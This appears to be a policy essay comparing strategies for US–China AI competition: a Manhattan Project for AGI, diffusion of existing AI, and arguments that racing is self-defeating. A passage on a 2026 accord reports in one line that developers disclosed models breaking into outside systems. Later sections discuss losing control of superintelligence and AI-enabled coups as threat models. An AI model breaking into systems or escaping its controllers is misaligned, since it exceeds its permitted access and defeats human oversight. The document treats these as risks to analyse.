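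### Comparing it with the Manhattan Project

People outside the commission have also compared AI development to building the atomic bomb. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). The comparison fits some parts of the wartime project better than others.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weakest on the goal. By 1941 British physicists had calculated that about eleven kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb, and in July 1945 a test explosion in New Mexico showed that a bomb design worked. There is no such calculation of what AGI requires, and no single test would prove that someone had built it. Uncertainty about method is a weaker objection, because the Manhattan Project faced it too and pursued several ways of making bomb material at once. An AGI project could hedge in the same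 way, and it could choose a narrower, measurable goal, such as automating AI research.

Ball's deeper objection to the comparison is that AGI may be more like electricity or the computer. Few people think of these as weapons, but no modern army can do without them, because they run the factories, supply lines and communications that make weapons useful. If he is right, a secret project that delivers one device to the army would miss most of AGI's value. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion would reply that the first system able to improve itself is a single prize, however people use it later.

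The government was the Manhattan Project's only customer. It owned the plants and hired companies to run them, and DuPont, which built the plutonium works at Hanford, took a fee of one dollar. Today's AI companies sell to the public, and those sales help to pay for their data centres. A DX rating that sent chips to a government project would take those chips away from the companies' commercial business. Gibbons quotes two experts who say the nuclear field has no equivalent to publicly releasing a powerful general-purpose tool that users can improve.

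Secrecy would be harder now. The Manhattan Project hid whole towns, but large data centres are visible from space, researchers move between companies, and the commission announced its proposal in public. Wartime secrecy also failed to protect the bomb's design. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists tested a close copy in 1949. Fuchs had come with the British team, and the project depended heavily on refugees and other foreigners. Ball's question about foreign staff is therefore hard to answer, because excluding them would lose talent but admitting them would carry some risk.

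A national AGI project's legal powers would be closer to those of the Manhattan Project than one might expect. General Leslie Groves began his work as head of the Manhattan Project by demanding the best available priority rating for materials, and the DX rating is a peacetime version of the same instrument. But Groves had the support of a country at war, and most of its industry was already working to government orders. A president who imposed comparable priorities in peacetime would be taking chips from hospitals, banks and car makers, and would have to defend that to voters and courts.

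The atomic bomb cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in today's money. By Segal's figures, private investors put at least three times that into American AI in 2024. Futurism cites an analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that attributed about 38 per cent of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025 to AI-related spending, though some economists dispute this. Investors are competing to fund AGI, which no company would have done for the bomb in 1942. A government could still add tens of billions of dollars, but its more distinctive contributions would be power lines and permits, protection by its intelligence agencies, and the authority to make competitors stop or cooperate. It could provide most of these without owning a laboratory.

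Ball also doubts that the United States would win a contest between governments. He quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who said in 2024 that China could build a gigawatt data centre in about six months and put a million chips in it, but had not yet chosen to concentrate its resources that way. American strength lies in private companies and capital markets, whereas central direction comes most readily to the Chinese state.

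### The objections

On the day the commission published its report, one of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the Pentagon. Critics looked for evidence of such a race and found none. Ball found that the report, which is nearly 800 pages long, mentions AGI only in the recommendation. He suspected that someone had inserted the idea to see how the public would react. The chapter on AI also refers to a model called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and this error added to critics' doubts. Some of them recalled the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in long-range missiles although the Soviet Union had four and the United States had dozens.

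Supporters can answer that a state racing to AGI would hide the fact, and that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission also saw classified material. They can also say that the advantage from AGI would be worth pursuing whatever China was doing. That last reply is the strongest, but it relies entirely on the claim that AGI would be decisive, and the commission offered no argument for that claim. *Two Loops*, a later working paper from the commission (March 2026), repeats the old definition of AGI but warns mainly about the data China gains by using AI in its factories. Controls on training chips may not prevent that advantage.

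Ball's longest complaint is that the commission left out almost everything a legislator would need to know: who would lead the project, who would own its product, and whether the public would ever get to use it. Ownership and purpose are too important to leave to a bill, because they determine whether the country is building a weapon, a public utility or a subsidised industry, though a commission that advises Congress can fairly leave smaller details to one. Ball also expected, in November 2024, that the next generation of large models would disappoint, and he questioned whether huge data centres would be worth building. The models of 2026 are far better than he expected, and companies have kept building data centres.

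A national project might also spur China to race, which would make the world less stable. Jim Mitre, who helped set up the Pentagon's AI office before joining the research organisation RAND, raises this concern in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025). He says such a project makes perfect sense if the only aim is an American lead. But he argues that AGI would raise five separate security problems, and warns against a strategy that solves one at the expense of the others. *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper published soon after the commission's report, bases its case against racing on similar reasoning.

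China can already see what American companies are doing, and it may find a private race led by firms with Pentagon contracts just as alarming as a national project. The official purpose of a national project would add to the provocation, because Chinese planners can interpret a company's data centre as a bid for profit but would have to treat a defence programme that aims to acquire AGI before China does as a military threat.

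Another concern is how much power such a project would put in a few hands. Gibbons compares the heads of frontier companies with the American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The company heads also make decisions alone that could eventually harm millions of people, though the harm from a released model would come later, when people misuse it. Her comparison counts against both private and state control. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants to take AI from people he calls oligarchs, but a state project would give their power to a president who already controls the army and the police.

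Elections, courts and Congress constrain a president more than they constrain a company's founder, but secrecy weakens all three. Harry Truman was vice-president for almost three months without learning what the Manhattan Project was making. If an AGI project is secret enough to keep out foreign spies, most of the people meant to supervise it will know very little about it.

### What Washington did instead

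Congress has told the Pentagon to study AGI but has not created a national AGI project. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" (U.S. Congress, 2025). A version of it became law that December, with the committee renamed the AI Futures Steering Committee. The law required the Pentagon to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. Under the law, the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and its other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services.

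The committee must meet at least every three months. Its duties are to make policy, assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and work out how commanders could override advanced AI systems. It cannot build anything, and its mandate ends on 31 December 2027. In March 2026, four weeks before the deadline for setting up the committee, Senator Jim Banks sent a letter asking the Pentagon for a briefing on its plans for it (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026).

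Banks also suggested that it study how Chinese leaders think about AGI, whether they hope to set off rapid self-improvement in AI, and whether the United States could detect a secret project. He takes the competition with China seriously, but more than a year after the commission had urged a race, he was still asking whether China was racing. The unclassified part of the committee's January report should give the public a first look at the Pentagon's answers. An amendment put before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June would have the Pentagon's AI office prepare for AGI as part of its regular work.

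The Genesis Mission aims to speed up science with AI, though it sounds like a Manhattan Project. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, in charge. In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, the mission's director, Darío Gil, complains that people focus too much on the AI, when the point is "AI for something". The mission's platform gives researchers a single login for commercial frontier models, simulation tools and the laboratories' data. After several delays, officials showed it in July 2026 in a recorded video that left some of the audience a little disappointed, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. The mission's largest award at the time was $60 million over three years to make nuclear plants quicker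 and cheaper to build. By October the mission had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* reports that about fifteen federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the mission, and that companies have promised a further $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help. In the same article, Gil says a lack of money is holding the mission back. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, and both houses of Congress refused. A Senate draft allows about $468 million for work related to Genesis, and temporary funding runs out on 11 December. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that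 Gil has had to deny diverting other research funds to the mission. In practice, Genesis is a government programme to deploy models that private companies have built. If Congress won't pay $1.2 billion for that, a crash AGI programme costing a hundred times as much has poor prospects.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence leaves control with the companies even more clearly. Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed it on 29 September 2026, after several developers had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the rest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes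 that the accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The government has kept a coordinating role. A June order set up a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it alongside officials including the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

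In early December the task force and the six companies agreed on the dates listed in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its own auditor and announce how it will implement its controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards in place for those controls, and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. Missing a date would not break any law.

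## The case for deploying the AI that already exists

People who would put deployment first think the country that invents a technology often gains less power from it than the country that uses it most widely. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has developed this idea most fully. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) examines why some states were better than others at adopting new technology on a large scale during past industrial revolutions.

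### Ding's diffusion theory

Ding thinks long-run growth comes from the spread of a general-purpose technology through many sectors, as Wellisz (2024) explains in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund. Ding was arguing against the theory of leading sectors. According to that theory, a few new industries grow very fast in each era, as cotton did in the late eighteenth century and steel and chemicals did a hundred years later. A country that gets into them first earns monopoly profits, and becomes the leading power if it can keep its rivals out for long enough.

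The theories also differ on when a technology matters. Leading-sector theorists look at an industry's early years, when it grows fastest. Ding looks several decades later, because a general-purpose technology does little for productivity until firms have found uses for it and changed how they work. A country that didn't invent the technology can therefore still come out ahead if it adopts it faster. Ding told the South China Morning Post (2026) that a "diffusion marathon" would decide the contest between the United States and China over AI.

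One of the book's three main historical cases is Britain's rise, from about 1780 to 1840. France had excellent scientists and trained an engineering elite, but Britain had many more people who could build, install and repair machinery. Ding gives the steam engine less credit than most popular histories do, because it spread too slowly to explain Britain's early lead, and gives more to the iron machines that changed one trade after another.

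The United States overtook Britain as the leading economy, although Germany had looked like the stronger challenger in the decades before 1914. German firms dominated the market for synthetic dyes, and German universities led the world in chemistry. Ding attributes America's success largely to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American manufacturers used to make guns, then sewing machines, bicycles and cars. American colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, and the profession agreed on common standards, so methods from one industry worked in the next.

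The third case is Japan's failure to overtake the United States. By the late 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and made about half the world's semiconductors. Many Americans expected it to become the leading economic power, and leading-sector theory gave them good reason to. Ding argues they were wrong because American firms spread computers through the rest of the economy faster, helped by universities that had set up computer science early and taught it widely.

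In all three cases, Ding gives the main role to what he calls skill infrastructure: the schools, professional bodies and shared standards that enable more people to work with a new technology. He also runs a statistical test across countries, which links broader software-engineering skills to faster adoption of computers. For AI, this means that a few hundred brilliant researchers matter less than many competent engineers who can adapt a model to the needs of a port, a hospital or an army depot.

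Ding's theory rests on only three cases, and each has other possible explanations. The United States also had a huge home market and cheap raw materials, and Japan's economy suffered from the collapse of a property and stock-market bubble. The cases support the claim that early leads in new industries can bring little lasting advantage better than they support the claim that skills alone decide the outcome. The theory also doesn't settle which country is ahead now. In 2024 Ding judged the United States better placed than China to build the skills that AI requires, but several later writers use similar reasoning to warn that China is pulling ahead.

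### What wider use is worth

Advocates of deployment care so much about the number of users because a weaker AI that is widely used can add more to an economy than a better one that is not. Suppose country A's AI raises output by 30 per cent wherever people use it, but only 20 per cent of the economy does. Country B's AI raises output by just 20 per cent, but 60 per cent of the economy uses it. Multiplying the two figures gives a gain of 6 per cent for country A's economy as a whole and 12 per cent for country B's.

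| Illustrative case | Gain where people use AI | Share of economy using it | Gain for the whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Country B | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Country A with much better AI | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Country A with wider use | 30% | 40% | 12% |

Country B gains twice as much from AI as country A does, even though its AI is weaker. To catch up without any new users, country A would need systems that raised output by 60 per cent. It could also catch up by using its present AI in twice as much of its economy.

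This calculation assumes that each part of the economy that adopts AI gains as much as the ones before it, but the first adopters probably have the most to gain. If the first fifth of country B's economy gained 20 per cent and the other two-fifths only 10 per cent, its total would fall to 8 per cent, and its advantage over country A would shrink from six percentage points to two. The calculation also leaves out the use of AI to improve AI, which could make country A's 30 per cent grow quickly. And it doesn't apply to abilities that need only one user, such as breaking into a rival's military network.

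The gap between the two countries' models may also be small. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an article from the Asia Society, argues that AI models are becoming a commodity. Among users of Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from several companies, the most popular model changed nearly every month in 2025. According to the article, Chinese models released around a recent Lunar New Year were within a few per cent of the best American ones, at about a tenth of the price, and a small Qwen model from Alibaba can run on an iPhone and perform about as well as the frontier models of a year earlier. Later in 2026, China's Moonshot AI topped a popular coding test with its Kimi K3, though the best American models still led on broader measures, according to Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*.

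If every country can get roughly the same AI, differences in how much they benefit will come mostly from how widely each one uses it. But this applies only to models that companies release generally. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and nobody else could make up for lacking it by adopting other models faster.

### No finish line

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2025) turned this thinking into advice for Washington in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a Foreign Affairs essay. Horowitz is a political scientist who worked on new military technology at the Pentagon, and Kahn is an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They want the United States to treat its competition with China as a marathon.

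Advocates of deploying existing AI begin with the lack of an agreed definition of AGI. If researchers can't say what would count as AGI, a policy of reaching it first has no clear goal. They add that AI is a broad family of technologies that improve at different times and in different ways. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly say, in a summary published by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold and that AI's effects will depend on its long-term diffusion.

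This is a strong objection to the congressional commission's proposal, which would have the government "acquire" AGI even though the commission had defined it in two incompatible ways. It is weaker against Aschenbrenner, whose argument depends on the automation of AI research. People could measure progress towards that without agreeing on what AGI means.

Horowitz and Kahn then turn to two older technologies, electricity and the combustion engine. Benjamin Franklin showed in 1752 that lightning was electricity, Alessandro Volta built the first battery in 1799, and Nikola Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s. Most homes didn't get power outlets until many years later. Thousands of people and companies contributed, and none of them captured the world market or stopped the others from inventing. The German engineer Nicolaus Otto built the modern combustion engine in 1876, but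 it took decades of improvement before cars became common. Companies in many countries then made fortunes from cars. The American company Ford dominated the early market because of how it made cars, although others had invented the engine.

The examples show that inventing a technology first does not guarantee lasting control of it. They are less useful for judging an intelligence explosion, because technologies like the dynamo cannot design better versions of themselves.

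Horowitz and Kahn also thought AGI was unlikely to be imminent, and this part of their essay has held up worst. They wrote that the best language models still had many of the weaknesses of 2022's models, including shallow reasoning, poor long-term memory and a tendency to make things up, and that GPT-5 looked like a normal advance. The models of 2026 are much more capable, so anyone persuaded mainly because AGI seemed far away has less reason to agree with the essay now.

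### Getting past the pilot project

Organisations often test AI and then fail to put it into regular use. Horowitz and Kahn cite estimates that more than 80 per cent of AI projects do not deliver results, and industry surveys in which 88 per cent of pilots never reach production. They also cite the research firm Gartner, which projected that organisations would scrap 40 per cent of their AI agents by 2027. They say these failures are commonly caused by AI that is hard to connect to existing systems or tools that do not suit the problem.

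A model that reads sensor data from aircraft engines can warn that a part is about to fail. To benefit from it, an air force must keep its maintenance records in a form the model can read. Mechanics must know when to trust a warning and when to check it. The supply system must release a new part before the old one breaks, which its rules may forbid. A better model would give more accurate warnings, but it would not change the rules on spare parts.

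The failure figures suggest that there is a lot to gain from learning to deploy AI well. They also show how easily money for deployment can be wasted, which complicates the case for spending more on it. But they are weak evidence about the AI of 2026, because they cover older tools, there is no common standard for failure, and Gartner's number was a forecast. A firm that tries ten uses and keeps only the best one may also still profit overall.

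Horowitz and Kahn propose remedies in three main areas:

- **Training.** Public employees of every kind would learn to use both general AI systems and those made for their own jobs. They would also learn about automation bias, the tendency to overestimate a machine's accuracy.
- **Data and equipment.** Agencies would modernise their hardware and computing power, and connect records that they have kept apart for decades.
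- **Procurement.** The government would probably spend billions of dollars over several years on buying AI, especially for the Pentagon.

Advocates of deploying existing AI mostly have mundane uses in mind, such as maintenance, logistics, cybersecurity, managing energy demand, and procurement paperwork. They hope that if AI works in a large bureaucracy, private companies will see less risk in adopting it, and that government orders will encourage suppliers to build practical products. There is a precedent from the early 1960s, when American missile and space programmes bought most of the first integrated circuits and helped bring down prices for everyone else. But those programmes were unusually well-funded customers with one demanding need, and an agency that has trouble sharing its own records is less likely to be a model for industry.

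Horowitz and Kahn advised the government to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models while the companies were offering them almost free. The Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic showed a risk in that advice. An agency that has reorganized its work around one company's model cannot easily change suppliers, so wide deployment also requires contracts and systems that make switching possible.

Horowitz and Kahn accept the pursuit of AGI as long as it does not come at the expense of near-term adoption. They want more support for university researchers, who lack the chips that big companies have, through a shared government facility called the National AI Research Resource. They also favour subsidies for chipmaking and investment in electricity supply, and say that some of these policies will bring more advanced AI sooner.

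Horowitz and Kahn are closer to Anthropic than either side's rhetoric suggests. Both sides want more capable AI as well as wider adoption, but Horowitz and Kahn put adoption first. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, includes both goals among the five races it describes, with one race to innovate and two to bring AI into national security organisations and into the economy.

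### Public support

Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu (2025) made the case to a wider audience in their New York Times essay *Silicon Valley Needs to Stop Obsessing Over Superhuman A.I.* Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on AI and was not opposed to competing with China. He and Xu, a researcher on technology and China, worried that American companies were neglecting the AI they already had, and pointed to data centres costing more than $100 billion and signing bonuses of over $100 million for researchers. They argued that careful use of existing models could bring many of the benefits people expect from AGI in science, education and health care.

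They also thought the fixation on AGI was alienating the public. In China, they wrote, companies were putting AI into hospitals, cars, home appliances and the messaging app WeChat, and people were more optimistic about it as a result. At a conference there, they saw grandparents and small children crowding round the exhibits. They thought Americans would also become more enthusiastic if they saw AI doing useful things, which would make further adoption easier.

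Schmidt and Xu offer little evidence that useful products cause the optimism. Chinese people may like new technology for other reasons, such as its association with their country's rise out of poverty. But public hostility has become a practical problem for the American industry. In 2026 New York state imposed a year-long moratorium on the largest new data centres, and JPMorgan warned that the backlash was starting to affect companies' finances, as Faster, Please! reports. Aschenbrenner's plan also requires a lot of construction. If voters refuse to allow it, the race to AGI will slow along with the rest of the industry, so people who favour the race also have a reason to want AI that the public finds useful.

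The comparison with China may be too simple. An undated CSET reply to Schmidt agrees that the American focus on large language models has distracted companies from practical uses, but says China is also pursuing AGI, by several technical routes. By contrast, Kyle Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology and that AGI is not their goal.

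Schmidt and Xu also cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which more than three-quarters of 475 respondents thought current approaches were unlikely to produce AGI. The survey recorded expert opinion in early 2025, before much of the recent progress. Schmidt also remained interested in AGI, and four months after the op-ed he wrote in *How the U.S. Can Lead* (Schmidt, 2025) that it could shift the global balance of power.

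### The "singularity delusion"

Sebastian Mallaby, a writer at the Council on Foreign Relations, and the computer scientist Sebastian Elbaum argued against the race on different grounds in *The AI Trilemma* (2026). The trilemma is that American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation going, but these aims partly conflict. They use "singularity delusion" to mean the belief that an intelligence explosion would make the leader permanently impossible to catch.

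In a June 2026 interview carried by the Council on Foreign Relations, Mallaby explained his doubts, which would hold even if AI advanced quickly. He rejects the assumption that very intelligent models will work out on their own how to be useful inside a company, a ministry or an army. A company that wants to give an AI its customers' data may need the customers' formal consent. Someone has to decide who is liable if the system makes a costly mistake. Departments will fight over who controls it and whose jobs change, and managers will insist on supervising it until they trust it.

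A laboratory might develop a remarkable model in one cluster of data centres, but running it for a whole economy takes many more chips and much more electricity. The country with the best model could therefore still lack the hardware and power to use it widely.

In Mallaby's best example of successful deployment, some Chinese cities pay cities upstream to keep river water clean. This has little to do with frontier models. It works because AI sensors can measure pollution immediately, so the cities downstream can check what they are paying for. The sensors are valuable because the cities also created a market around them. The example fits Ding's argument, since the gain came from changing an institution to suit the technology.

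AI can help remove these obstacles. Current models can write the software that links two old databases, tidy up records and draft a contract, which should shorten the office work involved in adoption. They will help less with consent, liability and trust, which depend on people agreeing. Governments can also override such obstacles when they are frightened enough. Anthropic's estimate that a state could field a new military capability within weeks is believable for a hacking tool that one small unit uses, but much less so for a logistics system that has to work in every depot and aboard every ship.

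Military history offers some support for Mallaby. In May 1940 France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, and many French tanks had thicker armour and better guns. But Germany had reorganised its forces around its tanks, fitting them with radios and grouping them into divisions that could move quickly together, and it defeated France in six weeks.

### What depends on when AGI arrives

Some of the arguments for deployment would fail if AGI were near, while others would still hold. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay reposted by Kritik Bakış, helps sort them. It contrasts a future in which AI improves itself into superintelligence with one in which AI is "bounded and jagged", with progress that eventually hits limits and abilities that remain uneven. In the superintelligent future, even a narrow lead could be decisive, which would justify enormous spending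 on the frontier. In the bounded one, adoption is the better investment. The essay also asks how easily followers can catch up.

If AGI is close and leads to an intelligence explosion, the marathon is the wrong comparison. Ding's historical cases unfolded over decades, which gave late starters time to learn. A follower would not have that time if the leader could turn a few months' advantage into military dominance. We could also no longer assume that existing models can supply most of what people want from AGI. Pursuing AGI is a distraction only if it is likely to fail, or if success would bring nothing very different from ordinary progress.

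AGI could also weaken Ding's case for human skills. Skilled people matter in his theory because someone has to adapt a general technology to each use. An AGI that could do an engineer's job could do much of this adapting itself, so a country might need fewer trained people if it had enough chips to run the AGI and was willing to let it make the changes.

Other arguments for deploying existing AI do not depend on when AGI arrives. A government that had built an AGI would still need data the system could read, secure computers to run it on, and officials able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Agencies that had spent several years deploying weaker models would have more of these things, as well as practice in keeping control of the AI they use. If a rival may soon have a powerful hacking system, governments also have reason to start using existing AI now to find and repair weaknesses in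 hospitals, power grids and military networks before an attack. Being first to AGI might not bring a permanent monopoly either. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology quoted by the Lowy Institute, expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence. He thinks that unless the advantage were immediately decisive, each country would still have to do well in the world that came afterwards.

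The right policy on chip exports can depend heavily on when AI starts to affect national power. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a newsletter reply to Anthropic, Ding argues that the basis of the debate changes if that takes ten years or more. Export controls may slow China's access to the best chips for now, but they may also push China to build its own advanced chip industry and lead suppliers to rearrange their business in ways that make later controls less effective. A government that expects the contest to be decided in 2028 can accept those drawbacks, but one that expects it to last until 2040 would face them for most of that time.

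## The case that a race defeats its own purpose

Some opponents of racing accept most of what its advocates say about superintelligence, including that it may come soon and could overturn the military balance. From this they conclude that a government that cares about its own survival should not race to build it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) made this case in detail a few weeks after a congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI.

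### How the reasons for racing become reasons against it

Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions that they think anyone who wants to race must make. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. That would require a sudden jump in capability, because rivals could match a gradual improvement, and a way to defeat nuclear deterrents. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to protect themselves. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but examine what would follow if both were true.

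The first danger is war. A government that expected another country's project to make its nuclear weapons useless would see that project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres or chip factories before the other country could finish. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons a rival of the United States might not attack, and doubt them all. The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. The United States might try to hide its project, but something so large would be hard to conceal. Or the rival might leave the project alone because it expected to win. In that case the race would be very close, and neither side would have time to spare for safety.

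Better security at American laboratories, which was Aschenbrenner's first demand, doesn't solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal the work, the American lead disappears. If they can't, China loses its peaceful way of keeping up and has more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that the first assumption makes loss of control both more likely and worse, though they take no position on how likely it is in general. An AI that could defeat the armed forces of every other great power could also defeat those of the country that built it. It would also need to be far ahead of rival AI systems, which probably means that AI had been improving extremely fast. Safety methods that worked on one generation might then fail on a much stronger one soon afterwards, and researchers would have little time to invent new ones.

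Even if the United States got past both dangers, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the rest of the country that the country had over its rivals. That would make a coup much easier, so a race meant to protect democracy from a foreign dictatorship could lead to a dictatorship at home. They would also have built the AI quickly and in secret, with no public say over which orders it should refuse.

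The step about loss of control is less rigorous than the rest. Fast progress leaves less time to solve the problem of control, but we can't infer from it how hard the problem is. The step about war holds only if rival leaders believe in the prospect of superintelligence early and firmly enough to risk nuclear retaliation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think politicians are more likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That would make an attack less likely, but the same politicians would probably underestimate the danger of losing control.

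Advocates of racing can also avoid much of the argument by making more modest claims about what AGI would bring. China would be unlikely to risk nuclear war over the long contest that Anthropic expects. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence, and that a state might gain more by spreading AGI through its economy than by inventing it. Their argument is therefore much stronger against Aschenbrenner's position than against Anthropic's. But advocates who make more modest claims also lose their reason for accepting extreme risks, or for putting AGI ahead of everything else a government could buy.

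### When the prize is smaller

In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question how much the winner of a race would gain. They doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers, partly because espionage might soon let the losers catch up. They also think advocates understate the harm racing would do, which includes making the nuclear balance less stable and safety research less effective. In their view, international cooperation, perhaps combined with carefully designed deterrence, could bring most of the benefits of racing at much lower risk.

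Critics can't fully rely on both papers, because if the winner of a race couldn't dominate anyone, its rivals would have less reason to start a war to stop it. Some risk of war would remain, though, because governments act on what they fear, and China might attack to prevent an advantage that the United States would never have gained.

The "Triple Risk" paper, by Dung, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and the political scientist Matthew Rendall, names three dangers: losing the race, provoking a war and losing control of the AI. Advocates of racing tend to overlook the danger of losing the race. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is visibly racing yet, but if an American crash programme prompted it to start, China might win.

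They also describe how a race could cause an unplanned war. Faster automation would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear state might let machines decide when to launch. The Soviet "dead hand", a partly automated system for ordering a retaliatory strike, is a precedent. The uncertainty about rivals' progress that worries Kreps could also lead two governments to each expect to win a war against the other, and one of them might not know that hackers had already got into its systems. None of this requires superintelligence, so these dangers also apply to Anthropic's long contest.

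Aschenbrenner argued that a long lead would address the danger of losing control by allowing time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues reply that even if the United States gained such a lead without provoking a preventive war, it would have to persuade or force China to accept its rules, with tolerable losses. It would also have to want to use its lead for safety work, and they see little sign of that in an administration that talks of "global AI dominance".

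### Why competitors cut corners

Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's work on preparing for AGI, warns that competition encourages developers to cut corners on safety ("Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster", in the collection by Kreps and colleagues). If a company spends three extra months testing a model, it alone loses customers and weakens its position, while everyone benefits if the tests prevent a disaster. Each company might be happy to wait if all the others did too.

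The more developers there are, the more the outcome depends on the least careful one. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse" and cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. People who dismissed safety concerns were running several of them.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled the problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's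 victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake only by setting its own safety just below *s* − *d*, which gives it about an *s* − *d* chance of a good result. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is better for the follower whenever *es* is greater than *d*, so the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1.

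With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.5, and the chance of disaster drops to 50 per cent. A lead of 0.5 would achieve the same reduction with enmity still at 1. Within this model, Aschenbrenner is therefore right that a longer lead allows more safety. But the two sides could get the same benefit by becoming less hostile, without either pulling further ahead.

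In the model, more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. More surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own. A team that knows it is slightly behind can work out how much safety it must give up to win. This is a problem for Sarah Kreps's hope that openness about progress would calm a race. It is less of a problem for an arms-control agreement, because inspectors who can show that nobody is racing remove the reason to sacrifice safety.

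Real competitors can also steal, regulate, negotiate or stop, but the model includes none of these options. We also cannot use it to estimate how dangerous a real race would be, because nobody can measure a laboratory's safety on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Two versions of the game

People often describe an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back as long as it believed the other would too. The table in their paper that is meant to show this seems to have two payoffs the wrong way round. These illustrative payoffs fit their description:

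| A state's choice | Payoff if its rival holds back | Payoff if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average, while racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Holding back is therefore better if *p* is above one half. Two governments that each saw a 60 per cent chance of the other holding back would both hold back, but at 40 per cent both would race, even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

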